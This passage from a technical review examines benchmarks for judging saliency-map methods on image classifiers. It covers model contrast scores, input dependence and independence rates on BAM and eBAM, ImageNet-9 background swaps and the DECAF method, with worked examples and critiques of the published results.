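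Doubling all of a method's values doubles its MCS but doesn't change the quotient, while adding a constant changes the quotient but not the MCS. If we add 0.05 to every pixel of the Gradient maps, the object's values in the two models become 0.140 and 0.069. The MCS is still 0.071, but the quotient falls from 4.7 to 2.0, below Grad-CAM's. So the quotient makes sense only if a saliency of zero means "no importance", and the MCS makes sense only if 0.1 means the same amount of importance for every method. The first assumption seems easier to defend for maps that keep only positive values.

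### The share of the map that falls on the object

MCR avoids the problem of scale by measuring what proportion of a map's saliency falls on the object. The formula that Li and colleagues print subtracts a term from itself, which would always give zero. This is apparently a misprint, since they describe a comparison between the object classifier and the scene classifier. The evident intention is

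$$\mathrm{MCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{T_{\text{object}}(f_o, I_k)}{T_{\text{map}}(f_o, I_k)} - \frac{T_{\text{object}}(f_s, I_k)}{T_{\text{map}}(f_s, I_k)}\right),$$

where $T_{\text{object}}$ is the total saliency on the object in image $I_k$, $T_{\text{map}}$ is the total over the whole map, and $N$ is the number of images. If 70 per cent of the saliency falls on the dog for the object classifier and 20 per cent for the scene classifier, that image contributes 0.5.

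The numerator in the printed formula is the object's mean saliency, but Li and colleagues can't have calculated the published values this way. The mean over the object's pixels divided by the total of the map is at most one divided by the number of those pixels, or 0.001 for an object of 1,000 pixels. Values such as 0.653 are possible only if the numerator and denominator are both totals or both means. The phrase "proportion of the overall saliency map" in their paper suggests that they used totals.

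By this measure, Grad-CAM falls from first place to last on ResNet50, with a score of 0.205, and Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation leads on both networks. It also has the highest quotient on both and the second-highest MCS, so its good result doesn't depend on the choice of measure. It probably does well because its contrastive step subtracts whatever supports "not this class" as much as it supports the class.

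MCR can rise even when only the saliency on the background changes. Suppose the saliency on the dog totals 10 for both classifiers, while the saliency on the background totals 10 for the object classifier and 40 for the scene classifier. The dog's share is then 0.5 in one map and 0.2 in the other, so the MCR is 0.3. Something like this may have happened with Guided Backpropagation on ResNet50, which has the lowest quotient in the table but an MCR of 0.301, almost equal to Gradient's.

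On VGG16, Guided Backpropagation has the second-highest quotient, so the claim that it barely responds to the model fits VGG16 less well than ResNet50, the network that Yang and Kim used.

### How much of this is resolution?

Li and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low MCR on ResNet50 to its coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells. On an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell is 32 pixels wide. If the edges of a square object 96 pixels wide run through the middle of the cells, the object touches a block of four by four cells, which is 128 pixels wide. Even a map that highlighted exactly those cells evenly would put only 56 per cent of its saliency on the object and the rest on the background.

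The coarse grid also causes errors in the scene classifier's maps. Scenery that matters to the classifier brightens cells that overlap the object's edge, so part of the object becomes bright too. This may account for some of Grad-CAM's 0.261 for this classifier.

VGG16's grid has 14 by 14 cells. The same object, placed the same way, touches a 7 by 7 block of these smaller cells, and a perfect map would put 73 per cent of its saliency on the object. Grad-CAM's MCR is indeed much better on VGG16, at 0.693.

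But resolution can't explain the whole improvement. Gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients produce a value for every pixel on both networks, yet their MCR rises by 0.33 to 0.36 from ResNet50 to VGG16, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM. If Grad-CAM benefited from the change of network as much as these methods did, the finer grid would account for only about 0.13 to 0.16 of its gain. One could test this directly by averaging the VGG16 grid down to 7 by 7 cells and recalculating MCR.

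Li and colleagues report that the rankings also changed with the hyper-parameters, even when the network design and the measure stayed the same, and they doubt that a ranking from BAM or eBAM would carry over to other data. Sampling error is negligible with this many validation images, but a difference such as 0.310 against 0.301 could easily disappear in a second training run. The example command on PyPI calculates MCS from ten random images, which is enough to try out the software, but the sampling error is probably too large to rank similar methods.

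### What a high score permits

A high MCS, well above the score for a random mask, is evidence that a saliency map reflects what the model was trained to use. The images are the same for both classifiers, so highlighting edges, or anything else that depends on the pixels alone, can't produce a high score. It helps to check the MCS before using a method to compare two models, for instance to see whether retraining has made a classifier rely less on the background.

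A method can get a high MCS and still rank the object and the background in the wrong order in both maps. Suppose it gives the dog 0.5 and the scenery 0.7 for the object classifier, and the dog 0.1 and the scenery 0.05 for the scene classifier. Its MCS is 0.4, a good score by the standard of the table above, but the dog should rank higher for the object classifier and the scenery should rank higher for the scene classifier. MCS is also an average over many images, so a method can score well overall and still produce a misleading map for a particular image.

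The MCR values partly answer the question for the object classifier. If no saliency is negative, the MCR is a lower bound on the object's average share of saliency in the object classifier's maps, because its share in the scene classifier's maps can't be below zero. With Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation on ResNet50, the object's share is at least 65 per cent. The object covers at most a quarter of the image, if eBAM's scaling limits refer to height and width. Every MCR in the table except Grad-CAM's on ResNet50 is above 0.25, so in those cases the object's share of the saliency is larger than its share of the image area.

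The same reasoning doesn't show whether the scene classifier's map is brighter on the object or on the scenery. With an MCR of 0.653, the object could receive anything up to 35 per cent of that classifier's saliency, and at 35 per cent it would be brighter than the scenery.

MCS also can't establish whether a method correctly measures how much a classifier relies on an object. Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV with the causal effects they had measured, and found that it tended to overestimate the object's importance when the object was strongly correlated with the label. TCAV ignores the size of an effect, so it can exaggerate a small one and still get a high MCS by separating a classifier that uses the dog from one that doesn't.

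Their four classifiers would also make a better target than Yang and Kim's ten, because the object's measured effect has four levels, while the accuracy drop over $k$ mostly has only two. Four classifiers are too few for a reliable correlation, but the experimenter could train more by varying how often the object appears in each class.

In *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, Wang and Wang (2021) used BAM without calculating MCS. They built a classifier that multiplies a grid of image features by a template for each class and adds up the products to get the class score. The products form the heatmap, so the heatmap always sums to the score. Wang and Wang trained this classifier once on BAM's object labels and once on its scene labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of other methods.

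Wang and Wang used a stricter standard than MCS. A method had to highlight the object when the labels were objects, and the scene when the labels were scenes. Most methods appeared to meet this standard by eye on an ordinary BAM image. On a randomly transformed image, Wang and Wang judged that their own heatmap covered the object better than Grad-CAM's. The evidence is thin because it consists of example pictures, and because the two classifiers in the second comparison received differently transformed copies of the image.

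BAM supplies the object masks, so the standard would be easy to apply on a larger scale. For each image, one could check whether the object's region gets higher attribution than the background for the object classifier, and lower attribution for the scene classifier. The share of images that pass both checks would directly measure how often a method ranks object and background correctly, and it wouldn't change if a method multiplied all its values by ten.

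## Comparing maps between two inputs: input dependence and independence

A researcher often has only one model and wants to know whether to trust its saliency maps. For this case, Yang and Kim propose two measures that keep the model fixed and change the image.

The input dependence rate (IDR) uses BAM's scene classifier and pairs of images that differ only in a pasted object. Take a photograph of a bedroom and paste a dog over a corner of the bed. The classifier labels both versions "bedroom". Suppose the corner of the bed has a region attribution of 0.40 in the map for the original photograph. In the map for the composite, the same pixels show the dog, and their region attribution is 0.15. The pair counts as a success for the saliency method, because the dog gets less attribution than the scenery it covers. If the dog got 0.45, the pair would count as a failure. IDR is the share of successes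 among $N$ pairs that the classifier labels correctly:

$$\mathrm{IDR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,g(x_k^{\text{dog}})<g(x_k^{\text{scene}})\,\big].$$

Here $g$ is the region attribution inside the dog's mask, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Yang and Kim treat 1 − IDR as a false positive rate, the share of images whose maps would mislead a reader about the dog.

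Both maps explain the same score of the same network, so IDR avoids some of the problems of comparing two classifiers. Multiplying all of a method's values by ten doesn't change its IDR. The size of the difference doesn't affect IDR, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.39 counts the same as a fall from 0.40 to zero.

As with MCS, rescaling each map from 0 to 1 can still distort the comparison. If the classifier relies more on the window once the dog hides part of the bed, the map's highest raw value rises, and the region's rescaled value falls even if its raw saliency stays the same.

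A high IDR also doesn't establish that a map ranks object and background correctly. IDR compares the dog's attribution with that of the pixels it hides and leaves out the surrounding scenery. If the hidden corner had an attribution of 0.6, the dog has 0.5 and the visible bedroom averages 0.2, the pair counts as a success, even though a reader of the composite's map would conclude that the classifier relied mainly on the dog.

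### Useless dogs and useful scenery

The argument for IDR has two premises:

1. The dog is useless to the scene classifier.
2. The scene pixels under the dog were useful to it.

If both are true, the region should get less attribution when the dog covers it. Yang and Kim introduce the idea with a grey square pasted onto every training image of every class, which they expect to matter less to the model than whatever it hides. They prefer objects to squares because a false highlight on a dog is more likely to mislead a person than one on a square.

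BAM's balanced design ensures the dog can't help the scene classifier be right. But the dog may still affect the classifier's score, and a saliency map is supposed to measure such effects.

IDR assumes that the covered scenery was useful in every image, but the evidence for this is an average. The scene classifier's accuracy rises by 1.5 points without the objects, a net gain of about 150 images in a test set of 10,000. The objects are pasted at random positions, so a dog may cover a pillow in one image and a bare wall in another. If the wall contributed nothing, the correct attribution for that region is about zero with or without the dog, and which of the two values is slightly higher is random.

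Yang and Kim also report in their text that removing the object raised the classifier's confidence in 86.7 per cent of the correctly classified images and left it roughly the same in the rest. However, their table appears to give 79.5 per cent for the scene classifier and 86.7 per cent for the object classifier, so the figure in the text may come from the wrong column.

With either figure, we have no clear reason to expect a lower attribution for the object in between 13 and 21 per cent of the images. If a perfect method split those images evenly between successes and failures, its IDR would be about 90 to 93 per cent. We therefore shouldn't assume that a method with an IDR of 98 per cent is better than one with 92 per cent.

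### When the dog counts against the class

Even a clear rise in confidence can have two causes. The uncovered scenery may support "bedroom", or the dog may have been evidence against "bedroom". In the second case the dog affects the output, and a map that highlights the dog could be correct.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the region adds a fixed amount to the "bedroom" score, which depends on whether it shows scenery or the dog. Removing the dog raises the score whenever the scenery's contribution is higher than the dog's. It doesn't follow that the scenery's contribution is larger in size, as these three invented cases show:

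| Scenery adds | Dog adds | Change in score when the dog is gone | IDR result if the map shows absolute values | IDR result if the map keeps only positive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | +2 | Success (3 against 1) | Success (3 against 1) |
| +1 | −3 | +4 | Failure (1 against 3) | Success (1 against 0) |
| −1 | −3 | +2 | Failure (1 against 3) | Tie (0 against 0) |

IDR assumes the case in the first row. In the second row, the dog affects the score three times as much as the scenery does, so a method that measures the size of the effect would correctly give the dog more attribution. IDR would count this as an error.

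Yang and Kim keep only positive values, which makes the test more consistent. The maps then show only support for the predicted class, so a dog that lowers the "bedroom" score should be dark in the map. But a reader may then think the classifier ignored the dog, when the dog actually lowered the score by 3. Yang and Kim's measures cover only false highlights, so they wouldn't detect this mistake.

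This solution also works better for some methods than for others. In Gradient x Input, a negative value means the pixel lowers the score relative to black, at least in a linear model. In a Gradient map, a pixel that supports the class can be negative just because it is dark, like the dark duck on the bright lake. Keeping only the positive values in a Gradient map therefore removes some of the dog's pixels because of their colour, whether or not they support the class.

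The cleaner version of BAM's removal check, which replaces the dog with other objects cut to the same outline, would also show how often the dog is evidence against the class. If the "bedroom" score were lower with the dog than with most of the other objects, the dog would be evidence against "bedroom" compared with those objects.

### Input dependence on BAM and eBAM

Yang and Kim found that Grad-CAM and Gradient had the highest IDRs on a set of 100 images. Chance, which they measured with random masks, is 50 per cent. They point out that Gradient requires the least computation, since many of the other methods calculate the gradient and then process it further. With 100 images, an IDR of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

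The larger eBAM set removes that source of doubt. But Li and colleagues define IDR in the opposite way to Yang and Kim, as the share of images in which the object gets more attribution than the scenery it covers, so a lower value is better. They report 0.005 for Gradient on ResNet50, which corresponds to 99.5 per cent in Yang and Kim's convention. The table converts all their results to that convention and adds each method's rank by MCS on the same networks.

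| Method | IDR, ResNet50 | IDR, VGG16 | MCS rank, ResNet50 | MCS rank, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 99.5% | 99.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.0% | 80.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.8% | 87.6% | 4 | 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 79.9% | 97.3% | 5 | 4 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 79.7% | 71.7% | 2 | 2 |

The conversion is exact only if there are no ties. Yang and Kim count a tie as a failure, while Li and colleagues count it as a success. A method that gave zero to every pixel would therefore get the worst possible result under Yang and Kim's convention and a perfect one under Li and colleagues'. Ties are most likely for methods such as Grad-CAM that set negative evidence to zero, because a whole region can then be zero in both maps.

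Every method does better than chance, and Gradient is far ahead. Guided Backpropagation's rank changes most between the two networks, from nearly last on ResNet50 to second on VGG16.

Li and colleagues write that Grad-CAM "falls back" on ResNet50, although it had been as good as Gradient on BAM. But their table ranks Grad-CAM second on ResNet50 and fourth on VGG16. They may only have meant that it no longer matches Gradient, which is true on both networks, or the two rows of the table may have been swapped. The printed figures don't fit the natural explanation for a poor result on ResNet50, which is that Grad-CAM's grid is coarser there. Their summary is also confusing because it says that more advanced methods derived from Gradient "obtain lower IDR", which is true only in Yang and Kim's convention.

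Gradient's 99.5 per cent is higher than the 90 to 93 per cent that a perfect method might get on BAM. The covered scenery may be useful more often in eBAM than in BAM, or Gradient may give pasted regions low values for some other reason. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could cut a dog-shaped piece out of another bedroom image and paste it onto the image as a control. The piece contains useful scenery, so its attribution shouldn't fall in nearly every image. If it did, Gradient would be responding to the pasting itself.

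It is also unclear whether Li and colleagues handled negative values as Yang and Kim did. In another test, they attribute the weak results of Gradient and Integrated Gradients to the negative gradients in these maps. If they kept negative values or took their absolute values when calculating IDR, the objection about sign would apply more strongly to the eBAM results.

### A patch that leaves the scores unchanged

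For the input independence rate (IIR), by contrast, Yang and Kim add a dog that leaves the model's output almost unchanged, and they expect the attribution of the region it covers to stay almost unchanged too.

An ordinary picture of a dog would usually shift the scores, so they search for a suitable one. Let $f(x)$ be the list of the model's scores for all classes and $\delta$ the change made to the pixels. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in small steps, to make this quantity as low as possible:

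$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| - \eta_1\|\delta\| + R.$$

The first term penalises any change in the scores. The second rewards a large patch, because otherwise the best solution would be to change nothing. The weight $\eta_1$ is 0.01. The last term, $R$, penalises impossible pixel values and changes outside the patch. The search starts from a picture of a dog and stays close to it, so the finished patch still looks like a dog.

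In Yang and Kim's example, the scores with and without the patch are a distance of 0.2 apart, while the list of scores has a length of 31.9. A difference this small changes the odds between any two classes by a factor of at most about 1.3. If the classifier gave "bamboo forest" a probability of 99 per cent before the change, it would still give it at least 98.6 per cent afterwards.

IIR is the share of images in which the region's attribution changes by less than a threshold $t$:

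$$\mathrm{IIR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|g(x_k+\delta_k)-g(x_k)|}{g(x_k)}<t\right].$$

Yang and Kim set $t$ to 10 per cent because they could see changes larger than this in most methods' maps. If the region's attribution goes from 0.40 to 0.43, the change is 7.5 per cent and the image counts as a success, whereas a rise to 0.50 counts as a failure. They also calculated the average relative change, which needs no threshold and ranked the methods in roughly the same order.

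The measure works for any model whose gradients are available, and the model doesn't have to be trained on composite images. The test set released on PyPI has 100 images of bamboo forests, and the model is a classifier trained on scenes without pasted objects. IDR's classifier was trained only on images with a pasted object. Yang and Kim expect different results for the two classifiers because of this difference in training. Training on pasted objects makes the gradient small for those objects, so they should get little attribution. Without such training, the model hasn't learned to ignore dogs, so Yang and Kim expect only that the attribution won't change.

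All methods except Grad-CAM and Gradient failed on more than 80 per cent of the images, so their IIR was below 20 per cent. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the dog especially clearly. Yang and Kim interpret these failures as cases where the map wrongly highlights the dog as important, and their example maps do show bright dogs. However, the formula uses the absolute change, so a region that becomes more than 10 per cent darker also counts as a failure.

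A relative threshold is also poorly suited to detecting visible changes. An image fails if the region's attribution rises from 0.020 to 0.023, although nobody could see the difference, but passes if it rises from 0.60 to 0.65, which is easier to see. Adding 0.5 to every pixel of every map would raise a method's IIR without making the method more accurate.

### Equal scores from unequal parts

If the patch did nothing, the scores could stay the same only if the scenery under it was also unimportant or other parts of the image made up for its loss. If the scenery was unimportant, the correct attribution would be near zero in both maps, where a relative change is least reliable. If the scenery did support "bamboo forest", the patch must support it by about the same amount. The region's total attribution should then stay the same, as IIR expects, even though the patch affects the score.

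Parts of the patch can also have strong effects that cancel out. Suppose a region has two pixels, and the model's score is 3 × first pixel − second pixel. The scenery has a value of 0.2 at both pixels, so they contribute 0.6 and −0.2, a total of 0.4. A patch raises the pixels to 0.4 and 0.8, so they contribute 1.2 and −0.8, and the total is still 0.4.

Before rescaling, Gradient x Input gives the region an average of 0.2 in both cases if we keep the negative value. If we set that value to zero, the average doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and the method fails IIR. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same numbers because the model is linear. Both methods calculate every contribution correctly, so the failure comes from discarding the negative contribution.

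In a real network, keeping the negative values wouldn't guarantee that Integrated Gradients passes the test. Completeness keeps the map's total over the whole image the same if the output stays the same, but saliency could still move between the patch and the scenery around it.

The search is quite likely to produce cancellation, because it starts with a dog that shifts the scores, and the search then adjusts the pixels until the shift is gone. The dog might still lower the "bamboo forest" score by 3 while the adjusted pixels raise it by 3. To check, the experimenter could replace half of the patch with the original scenery. If the scores moved a lot, the patch would contain opposing effects, and some highlighting would be correct. If the scores didn't move whichever part was replaced, the case for calling the highlights false would be much stronger.

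Yang and Kim take the poor results of Gradient x Input and Integrated Gradients as a reason to doubt the common practice of multiplying a map by the image. The possibility of cancellation weakens this conclusion. Cancellation explains the poor results of Guided Backpropagation less well, because its maps also kept showing the dog's edges in Yang and Kim's ten scene classifiers, even where removing the dog hardly changed the accuracy.

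### Why Gradient passes

The search follows gradients, so it might favour Gradient, the saliency method that displays them. Yang and Kim describe the search as moving the image in a direction perpendicular to the gradient, where a small step leaves the score unchanged. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every image, so Gradient would pass IIR with any patch, even one that completely changed the output.

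Real networks aren't linear, and the search minimises a quantity with no term for the gradient of the finished image, so it doesn't directly reward a patch for leaving the Gradient map unchanged. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients and still did badly. The Gradient method could still have an indirect advantage. One could test for this without gradients by trying many slightly altered pictures of dogs and keeping those that leave the scores unchanged.

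I find noise a more likely explanation.

Region attribution is an average over many pixels, so a map can change almost everywhere while the average stays the same. Suppose a useless method fills each map with new random values between 0 and 1. For a patch of 5,000 pixels, the region attribution would be close to 0.5 and would typically differ by about 1 per cent between two maps, so the method would pass IIR on practically every image.

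Li and colleagues provide some evidence that Gradient benefits from this averaging. They didn't calculate IIR, which they regard as an extension of ordinary stability tests, but they measured how much whole maps change after adding a small amount of random noise to a photograph. Gradient was the least stable of seven methods, with an average change of 0.168, compared with 0.013 for Grad-CAM. Gradient's good IIR therefore probably doesn't come from maps that stay the same pixel by pixel. SmoothGrad, which averages out much of the noise in Gradient maps, apparently failed IIR.

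Random maps would score only 50 per cent on IDR, so noise can't explain Gradient's results. Gradient maps must contain some information about the pasted object to reach 99 per cent on eBAM.

### Why the three measures disagree

Grad-CAM did well on all three measures in 2019, while Gradient did well on IDR and IIR but not on MCS. Much of this difference comes from scale. Gradient's averages are so low that, on eBAM with ResNet50, its MCS would be far below Grad-CAM's even if it gave the object an average of zero in the scene classifier. Low values don't put Gradient at a disadvantage on IDR, which counts only the direction of a change, or on IIR, which divides the change by the region's original value.

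Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation has the opposite profile, ranking second by MCS on both of Li and colleagues' networks and last by IDR. Li and colleagues call its attributions unreasonable, but it gives the object an average attribution of only 0.025 in the ResNet50 scene classifier. Its contrastive step sets much of the map to zero, so the covered scenery may often have had almost no attribution before the object was pasted. If pasting the object raises the region's attribution from 0.020 to 0.025, IDR records a false positive, even though the object is nearly black in the map.

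Across the five methods, the rank correlation between MCS and IDR is 0.2 on ResNet50 and −0.5 on VGG16. With so few methods, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, and there is no sign that the two measures agree.

Yang and Kim conclude that the best method depends on the task and on the measure that suits it. To better suit someone who reads single maps by eye, IDR could count a failure only if the dog is visibly brighter than the scenery it covers, for instance by 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation would probably do much better on that version because its average for the object is so low. Grad-CAM's result would be harder to predict because its brighter maps leave more room for visible errors.

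## Measuring background reliance by swapping backgrounds: ImageNet-9

Unlike BAM's classifiers, which learn from composite images, most image classifiers learn from ordinary photographs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 in *Noise or Signal* to measure how much these classifiers depend on the background. They change an object's background at test time and count how many more mistakes the classifier makes.

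### The images

ImageNet-9 groups 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images (4,050 test images in all). Xiao and colleagues grouped the classes because they needed photographs with a rectangle already drawn around the object, and the individual ImageNet classes have too few of these.

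They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from a rectangle and sorts the pixels inside it into object and background. GrabCut makes mistakes, so they checked the test images by hand and removed those where the cut-out had missed the object or kept much of the original background. They didn't do this for the training images.

To make an empty background, they delete the whole rectangle around the object and fill the hole with repeated copies of the largest strip of scenery outside it. They decided against using a neural network to fill the hole because the network might have learned its own associations. For example, it might add an insect when filling in a missing piece of a flower.

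From these parts they made eight versions of the test set:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with repeated scenery | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black, in the object's shape | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
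| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in the list |

Comparing Original with Mixed-Rand would not isolate the effect of the background. A bird in Mixed-Rand has a new background, but it also has rough edges from GrabCut and perhaps a fringe of its old sky, and any of these could cause a mistake. Mixed-Same is a better baseline for Mixed-Rand because it has the same rough edges and fringes, but its backgrounds still suit the class. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), which scores 40 ImageNet classifiers, also warns that pasting alone can change a classifier's predictions.

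### The background gap

The background gap is the accuracy that a classifier loses when the backgrounds stop matching the class:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

The table shows the calculation for two ResNet50 networks. One was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other was trained on only the nine broad classes, with all the ImageNet photographs in those nine.

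| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Between Original and Mixed-Rand, the ImageNet network loses 19.9 points and the nine-class network loses 20.7, so these two conditions alone would make the networks look almost equally dependent on backgrounds. Mixed-Same separates them, because moving objects to another background of the same class already lowers the ImageNet network's accuracy by 13.9 points but the nine-class network's by only 6.4. The last row of the table supports the ranking by background gap, since the nine-class network is also much better at guessing the class from scenery alone, where chance is 11 per cent.

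The difference between 6.0 and 14.3 points is far larger than sampling error, which is less than 2 points for a gap measured on 4,050 images. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain it. They suspected that learning finer classes forces a network to rely on the object, but when they trained networks on the same photographs with 144 classes instead of nine, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points. Training on more images barely changed the gap.

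One reason may be that the nine classes are too broad for the background gap to capture all of the ImageNet network's reliance on context. "Bird" covers both ostriches and ducks, so an ostrich on a lake counts as having a same-class background. A network that has learned to associate ostriches with dry grass could lose accuracy on such images, but this loss would be part of the drop from Original to Mixed-Same, which the background gap leaves out. Pasting each ostrich onto another ostrich's background would test this. If accuracy recovered, some of the 13.9-point drop would reflect reliance on context rather than rough edges.

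The gap is also slightly too small because some of the random backgrounds still come from the right class. If Xiao and colleagues drew the random class evenly from all nine, one background in nine did, and the loss from a background that is always wrong would be 9/8 of the gap, or about 6.8 and 16.1 points. Mixed-Next backgrounds always come from the wrong class, and the nine-class network scores 71.2 per cent on them, 18.7 points below Mixed-Same. But Mixed-Next pairs each class with only one other, so it may happen to contain some especially confusing combinations.

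### Fooled by some background, or in need of their own

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made the nine-class ResNet50 predict "insect" for 52 per cent of the objects that weren't insects.

The 87.5 per cent figure is a poor guide to the effect of a typical background, because an object counts towards it if any one of many backgrounds fools the classifier. Suppose each background had a 0.2 per cent chance of fooling the classifier, independently of the others. With 1,000 backgrounds, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.998^{1000}$, or about 86 per cent. The background gap better measures how often an ordinary change of background causes a mistake.

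Xiao and colleagues say that an image needs its background if the classifier classifies the original photograph correctly but misclassifies the same object in Mixed-Rand. By this definition, about 35 per cent of the test images need their background.

This figure comes from a third network, trained on the small set of 5,045 images per class. It scores 86.0 per cent on Original, 73.8 on Mixed-Same and 53.6 on Mixed-Rand. Of the 32.4 points it loses between Original and Mixed-Rand, 12.2 are lost on Mixed-Same, where the background still suits the class. The 35 per cent therefore includes many images on which the network fails because of the editing or because the particular scenery of the original photograph is gone. The network's background gap of 20.2 points is probably closer to the share of images where the class of the background determines the answer.

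### Newer models

Backgrounds still affect recent models. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests three image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. All three are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and exchange information between the patches at every layer. They were trained on captioned images using different methods. To test them on ImageNet-9, the paper keeps each encoder fixed and trains a linear classifier on its output.

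| Training method | Original to Mixed-Same | Original to Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 points | 17.21 points | 11.3 points |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 points | 18.67 points | 12.1 points |
| SigLIP | 7.03 points | 18.09 points | 11.1 points |

The background gap is the second drop minus the first. LeVLJEPA, the paper's own method, has the smallest drop under both changes, as the paper reports. But SigLIP has the smallest background gap, because more of its accuracy loss already occurs under the first change, which keeps the class of the background the same. The three gaps are within about a point of one another, so they are not clearly different on 4,050 images. All three lie between the gaps of Xiao and colleagues' two ResNet50 networks.

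Comparing same-class with random-class backgrounds also treats every wrong background as equally wrong. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, instead place backgrounds on a scale according to how dissimilar their class is to the object's. They estimate the similarity between ImageNet classes from the final layers of ten trained classifiers, then paste objects onto backgrounds from increasingly dissimilar classes. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell as dissimilarity grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points from one end of the scale to the other. These losses can't be compared with background gaps because the models had to choose among 1,000 classes.

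On a minority of the backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural scenes, accuracy rose as the object and background classes became less similar. A background from a similar class can evidently lower accuracy as well as raise it, perhaps because it provides evidence for another class that is easily confused with the object's. ImageNet-9's average would hide such cases, so checking a saliency map for one image requires measuring the effect of the swap on that image.

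### From two example maps to a test

Xiao and colleagues' evidence about saliency maps consists of two images. They trained a network on Mixed-Rand, where the background doesn't help predict the class, and compared its maps with those of the network trained on Original. For both images, the Mixed-Rand network's map highlights more of the object.

The maps differ in the right direction, because the network trained on Mixed-Rand has no background gap (71.3 per cent on Mixed-Same and 71.5 on Mixed-Rand), while the other network's gap is 20.2 points. The two networks would also suit a model contrast score better than BAM's two main classifiers do, because they predict the same nine labels. But two pictures can't show how often the maps differ in this way. Xiao and colleagues could have measured this by calculating the object's region attribution for all 4,050 test images.

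A test for individual images would take three steps:

1. Pair each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image that contains the same object in the same place.
2. Measure how far the probability of the true class falls when the background changes.
3. Draw a saliency map for the Mixed-Same image alone, and check whether the images with brighter backgrounds are the ones with larger falls.

The third step could use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image that relies on its background gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image that doesn't. Suppose the background's share of the saliency is 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 in three images that rely on their backgrounds, and 0.5 and 0.2 in two that don't. The image that relies on its background has the higher share in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would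 give 0.5 on average.

Even a perfect saliency method would probably not reach 1.0 here. The fall depends on the new background as well as the old one, and a map of the Mixed-Same image contains no information about the new one. If the new background for a bird on a lake happens to be another lake, the bird's probability may hardly change, even though the classifier relied on the first lake. Averaging the fall over many replacement backgrounds would reduce this problem.

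### DECAF

In *DECAF*, You (2026) tested 72 models on paired images of this kind. His proposed method, DECAF, takes two images that differ in one respect, such as the background, and tracks how differently the model responds to them as both gradually emerge from a common blur. It doesn't produce a heatmap.

Let $r(t)$ be the probability of the true class in the first image minus its probability in the second, at stage $t$ of this process. Both images are the same blur at $t=0$ and complete at $t=1$, so the final difference is $d=r(1)$. If $|d| \ge 0.02$, DECAF counts each $r(t)$ with the same sign as $d$ as evidence and each $r(t)$ with the opposite sign as contradiction. If $|d|$ is smaller, DECAF counts every $r(t)$ as fragility. The response magnitude is the average of $|r(t)|$ over all stages, and it equals the sum of evidence, contradiction and fragility.

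For example, four equally weighted stages might have differences of 0.10, −0.10, 0.30 and 0.40. The final difference is positive, so the three positive values count as evidence, which comes to (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40)/4 = 0.20. The negative value counts as contradiction, which comes to 0.10/4 = 0.025. The response magnitude is the sum of the two, 0.225.

Of the 72 models, 24 were existing ImageNet classifiers. The other 48 were trained for the study, using six network designs, four versions of ImageNet-9 (Original, Mixed-Rand, Mixed-Next and Only-FG) and two training runs for each combination. The four versions should produce networks that rely on backgrounds to very different degrees. The image-by-image comparison used 32 of the models and 768 objects, giving 24,576 model-object pairs.

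You calls a pair background-reliant if the model classifies the Mixed-Same image correctly and the swap to Mixed-Rand either changes the predicted class or lowers the probability of the true class by at least 0.20. He then checked how well three scores identify the reliant pairs. The size of the final difference has the highest AUROC (0.960), followed by DECAF's evidence score (0.930) and the response magnitude (0.900).

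The final difference has an advantage by construction, as You points out, because it is calculated from the classifier's outputs for the two complete images, which also determine whether a pair is reliant. It still falls short of 1.0 because the size of the difference doesn't always match whether the pair is reliant. A swap that raises the probability by 0.30 produces a large difference, but the pair isn't reliant. A swap that lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.48 can change the predicted class, though the difference is only 0.03.

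The evidence score shares some of this advantage, because DECAF sets it to zero whenever the final difference is below 0.02, and few of those pairs can be reliant. Its lead over response magnitude is therefore not independent support for following the model through the blur. The same person also developed the method and chose the score, the definition of reliance and the thresholds, so the test itself is not independent.

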